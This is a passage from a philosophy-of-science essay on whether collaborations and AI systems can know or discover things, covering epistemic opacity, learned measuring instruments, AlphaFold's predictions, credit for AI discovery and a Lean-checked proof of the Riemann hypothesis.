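Whether a collaboration knows its results depends largely on what we mean by "know". Vaesen says that if knowing only means having correct information, even a traditional philosopher could agree that a computer knows things. If knowing requires conscious belief, a collaboration probably knows nothing beyond what its members know. Giere doubts that there is yet a definite answer to whether minds extend beyond people. He expects researchers to settle the question, if at all, through many separate decisions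 about how best to develop a science of cognition.

Some disagreements are about both facts and the meanings of words. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique describe the philosopher Bryce Huebner's proposal that a group has a mind only if no central part of it collects all the information and makes the decisions. He regards CERN as a strong example because its groups evaluate information locally and keep each other informed through short reports. Sociologists could follow the reports to check whether CERN works this way, but that would not show whether an organization that works this way has a mind.

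Deciding who should answer for a paper with 3,000 authors means deciding what rules scientists ought to adopt. Facts and definitions alone can't settle that, but facts are still relevant. If replacing a collaboration's leaders does nothing to prevent the next mistake, that supports Palermos's case for holding the group responsible as well. Editors could also find out whether journals that state what each author contributed correct errors sooner than journals that only list names. If they do, other journals would have a good reason to adopt the practice, whether or not a collaboration can know anything.

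## Apparatus that draws its own inferences

The person in Giere's example, who multiplies on a desktop computer, could check the answer on paper. Nobody could check a modern weather forecast that way, because the computer does far more calculation for each forecast than a meteorologist could do in a lifetime. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson took about six weeks to work out a single six-hour forecast by hand.

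Apparatus that draws its own inferences is hard to account for, whether we start from the person using it or from the task. If a computer's calculations are part of a meteorologist's own thinking, then most of her thinking about tomorrow's weather consists of steps she has never seen. If we say instead that people and computers produce the forecast together, we still have to explain why anyone is justified in believing it.

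### Steps that nobody can survey

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that computer simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) replied that such methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". One of his reasons is what he calls epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. A published proof is opaque to a student who has not read it, but not essentially so, because she could read it. A large simulation is essentially opaque to every human because it takes too many steps too quickly for anyone to follow.

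Humphreys notes a parallel between simulations and research that people divide among themselves. No one person could check the whole measurement of the Higgs boson's mass, for example. But in divided research, each part usually has somebody who understands it, whereas nobody goes through most of the steps of a simulation.

Frigg and Reiss compare an ordinary pendulum, whose equation is easy to handle, with a double pendulum, whose equations need a computer. They say the terms of the equations relate to the world in the same way in both cases. That seems right, but the reasons for believing the predictions differ. We can follow the derivation for the ordinary pendulum, but for the double pendulum we have to rely on the program and on tests of it. Humphreys adds that this opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions for the double pendulum.

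He also distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which people do science partly with machines, from an automated one, in which machines do all of it. He found the automated scenario more interesting but expected the hybrid one in the near term. In the hybrid scenario, people have to evaluate methods that exceed their abilities, which he calls the anthropocentric predicament. The system in *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) is still a hybrid. An AI model plans measurements and interprets the results, but researchers set the goals and verify the physics. Separate software keeps the instruments within authorized limits.

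*Embodied Science* (2026), which is about AI systems that run experiments, describes instruments as "artificial scientific senses" through which these systems perceive. In this description, the AI system takes the biologist's place in Toon's argument about microscopes. Van Fraassen could reply that what the system detects is observable only if we admit the system to our epistemic community.

### Instruments that learn from examples

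A mercury thermometer relies on a fixed rule, that mercury expands by a known amount for each degree. Physics explains this expansion, and anyone can check the scale in melting ice. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, examines instruments whose rule for turning raw data, such as the pixels of a scan, into a quantity comes from training on examples. The choice of examples, the design of the model and the formula that scores its errors during training are all part of the measuring procedure.

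Suppose two hospitals train neural networks to measure tumours, using outlines drawn by their own radiologists. One hospital's radiologists leave out the blurred rim around a tumour and the other's include it. For a round tumour 20 millimetres across, not counting a rim 2 millimetres wide, one network should give an area of about 314 square millimetres and the other about 452. The measurements would differ even if both networks reproduced their radiologists' outlines very well, because the two groups of radiologists put the edge of a tumour in different places.

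Žliobaitė (2026) says that people who use a learned model as an instrument implicitly expect its readings to stay stable as long as the measured quantity does. A hospital that retrained its network on new outlines could lose that stability without noticing, because the new version might score just as well in tests.

We usually estimate uncertainty after taking a measurement. A balance reads 5.2 grams, and we add that it could be off by 0.1. Žliobaitė argues that with learned instruments, uncertainty about the training data and the model helps determine what counts as a measurement outcome. The tumour example partly supports this, because there is no single area for the networks to get wrong until somebody decides how to treat the rim. But radiologists could disagree about the rim before anyone trained a network. The network makes the disagreement harder to see, because later users get only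 a number and may not know that anybody made a choice.

Deciding what is signal and what is noise used to be part of a scientist's reasoning. A learned instrument does some of this before any scientist sees a result, so Žliobaitė thinks it blurs the line between instruments and agents, but does not credit it with intentions, understanding or agency in a strong sense. The instrument performs a cognitive task, which is part of what people mean by "agency", but it is not responsible for the result. The people who build it, choose its data and use it share that responsibility, and Žliobaitė warns that they may let a confidence score replace their own judgement.

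Older instruments also relied on assumptions, but radio astronomers, for instance, can state theirs and change them. A neural network's assumptions are spread across a huge number of parameters. Techniques for explaining its outputs can highlight the features behind one reading without showing whether the measurement is valid. Researchers can still retrain the network on different data and see what changes, but they may not know which assumption they have altered.

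### AlphaFold's untested predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. By 2020 biologists had collected about 170,000 structures, mostly from slow and costly experiments such as scattering X-rays from crystals. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its developers trained it on chains with known structures, adjusting its parameters until its output matched them. By 2024 it had predicted more than 200 million structures.

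Most of the known structures used to train AlphaFold 2, the version from 2021, came from proteins packed in crystals. Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 normally gives one shape for each protein, and that shape may be the one the protein takes in a crystal.

Drug researchers often use the predicted structures without testing them, and experiment only on the molecules they design later. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether such predictions are scientific knowledge. Nobody knows a general principle of protein folding, so we have to reject one of three plausible claims:

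1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows in the right way from a theory, law or mechanism that science already knows.
3. Nothing can be scientific knowledge if it is strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares relying on AlphaFold's record of accuracy instead of a theory to relying on the odds in a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know that hers will lose. Zakharova also imagines a guru with a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, and finds it implausible that the guru's predictions would be knowledge.

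Zakharova therefore gives up the claim about opacity. On this view, AlphaFold embodies some principle of folding, which is part of scientific knowledge even though no scientist knows it. This draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge need not be in anybody's mind. Such knowledge must be expressible in a sentence, come from a process that filters out falsehoods, and be used in further research or decisions. AlphaFold's predicted structures meet these conditions fairly well, since researchers review its accuracy and use the structures in their work.

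The hidden principle is a harder case, because researchers use only the structures AlphaFold predicts. Zakharova thinks the difference is slight, since the principle influences research through those structures. But there may be no such principle, since AlphaFold could be relying on shortcuts that do not reflect how proteins fold, a possibility Zakharova leaves open. Nobody can decode the network now, but somebody may learn to, in which case the opacity was never strong.

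It seems easier to give up the demand for a known theory. People measured temperature long before physicists had a good theory of heat, by checking thermometers against each other and against melting ice. Biologists have likewise tested AlphaFold on structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Zakharova considers a similar solution, but objects that it shows only that the predictions are reliable, while the principle behind them remains unknown. That was also true of early thermometers. The tests also give a biologist more than the odds give someone holding a lottery ticket, because AlphaFold's output depends on the particular protein, whereas the odds are the same for a winning ticket and a losing one. For proteins very unlike those in the tests, she has much less evidence that the predictions are reliable.

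No scientist has looked at most of the 200 million structures. Giere would have to say that the unexamined ones are not yet knowledge. Vaesen complained that Giere would have to say the same of a brilliant report written by a computer. On the thermometer view, a biologist can come to know a structure by looking it up, and Giere could agree.

### Bell Burnell's pulsar

Part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, rather than to the AI system itself. Some philosophers think no AI system could have earned credit for a discovery. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, quote two requirements from a 2025 paper by Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini: a discovery must express or be linked to the finder's competence in the field, and the finder must have some insight into that competence.

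These requirements explain why the farmers who struck pieces of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not make a scientific discovery, while the palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, did. The palaeontologists knew where to search and what to look for. AI seems to fail both requirements, because we often cannot tell whether a network used relevant features or accidental ones, and the network itself is poor at estimating how reliable its output is.

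Duede and Friedman answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. Bursts were coming at regular intervals from one patch of sky. She could not explain them, but she kept collecting data and told her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source was the first known pulsar. If discovery required the competence to explain a finding's significance, Bell Burnell would not have discovered the pulsar, a conclusion Duede and Friedman call absurd.

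They propose that discovery consists in successfully revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap when she found something that astronomers could not account for, while the discovery of *Tiktaalik* bridged one that biologists had already identified. They argue that an AI system can do either, regardless of which capacities it lacks.

Their main existing example concerns packing items into as few equal bins as possible without knowing which items come next. A standard rule puts each item wherever it leaves the least space. If one bin has 5 units left and another has 8, an item of size 4 goes into the first and leaves 1 unit, which may never be used. Researchers gave a language model a program with the rule missing. The model wrote candidate rules, other software tested and scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as examples. After about a million rounds,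 this produced a new rule that packs items tightly but tends not to leave gaps too small to use.

Bell Burnell's case is weaker support than it looks. She had helped to build the telescope, and she recognized the scruff because she had learned what stars and interference looked like on its charts. She was competent in the field, even if she could not yet explain the signal. The gap account may also require some competence. Duede and Friedman say that a child who falls through a hole into a Roman emperor's buried palace has not succeeded in revealing a gap. Bell Burnell seems to differ from the child because she noticed an anomaly and investigated it, which takes skill. Duede and Friedman could accept a modest requirement of this sort and argue that some AI systems meet it.

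They also need to explain why a calculator discovers nothing. They say it only speeds up work that people could in principle do already, but with unlimited time people could also have tried a million packing rules. If we instead consider what people can do in practice, as Humphreys recommends, a fast enough calculator also bridges gaps. Researchers also chose the packing problem and wrote the scoring program, much as people chose the quantities for BACON.

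Duede and Friedman think AI may instead fail a social condition, which requires a discoverer to have the standing to present the finding to the relevant scientific community. Standing might mean that colleagues trust the discoverer, that she takes part in giving and asking for reasons, or that she has the right credentials. They grant that most existing AI systems lack standing, but they regard this as a historical accident that science could change. They suspect there are few principled reasons for withholding standing from systems that make essential contributions. That is plausible for credentials, but less so if standing includes having to answer for a result, since a community needs somebody to defend or withdraw a finding. Duede and Friedman partly allow for this, because they do not think AI systems should count as scientists or receive prizes.

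### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a function that encodes the prime numbers can equal zero. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no paper that a person could read. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

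In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are in a formal language. A core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The day after the release, the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof. Its checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
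- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard's Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), reports that Lean has had a bug that could matter when it checks a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the mathematicians who verified Alpöge's proof used several checkers for this reason. The checkers' agreement is the kind of evidence Hacking found in the agreement between different microscopes, since different programs are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they share a fault.

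Running more checkers does not help with Buzzard's question about the formal statement. Suppose someone set out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defined "prime" to include all odd numbers. Lean would accept an easy proof that revealed nothing about primes. Mismatches also happen in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026), says that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

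The Riemann proof is opaque in a different way from AlphaFold. Anyone can examine a particular line of the code, and the argument rests on axioms that mathematicians know, so it meets Zakharova's demand for a known basis. But nobody can go through all of it. According to Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team had already used Lean to verify and simplify a proof they did not fully understand, about which its author, Peter Scholze, had small lingering doubts. In that case, though, a person had written the argument and could explain it.

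Mathematicians seem justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody has yet followed the whole argument, because Lean checks every step more strictly than a human referee would. Justification therefore more plausibly requires somebody to have good grounds for trusting the process than to follow the whole argument. Mathematicians have such grounds, because people compared the formal statement with the hypothesis and ran the checkers. Giere could say that these people turned the code into knowledge by endorsing it, but they had not read most of the argument, so they were endorsing the checking.

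AI could also take over some of this work. A model might compare formal statements with ordinary ones, and mathematicians might trust it because of its track record, as biologists trust AlphaFold. In Humphreys's automated scenario, no person would look at the statements at all. Even then, a formal statement would be correct only if it expressed the question mathematicians meant to ask.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and say that scientists would still want to understand how it did so. They draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that understanding a phenomenon requires a theory whose characteristic consequences scientists can recognize without exact calculation. Krenn's programs design experiments that no physicist had found, and people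 usually need weeks to work out the physics behind one. Alpöge's proof will probably take much longer to understand. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting its ideas will take years.
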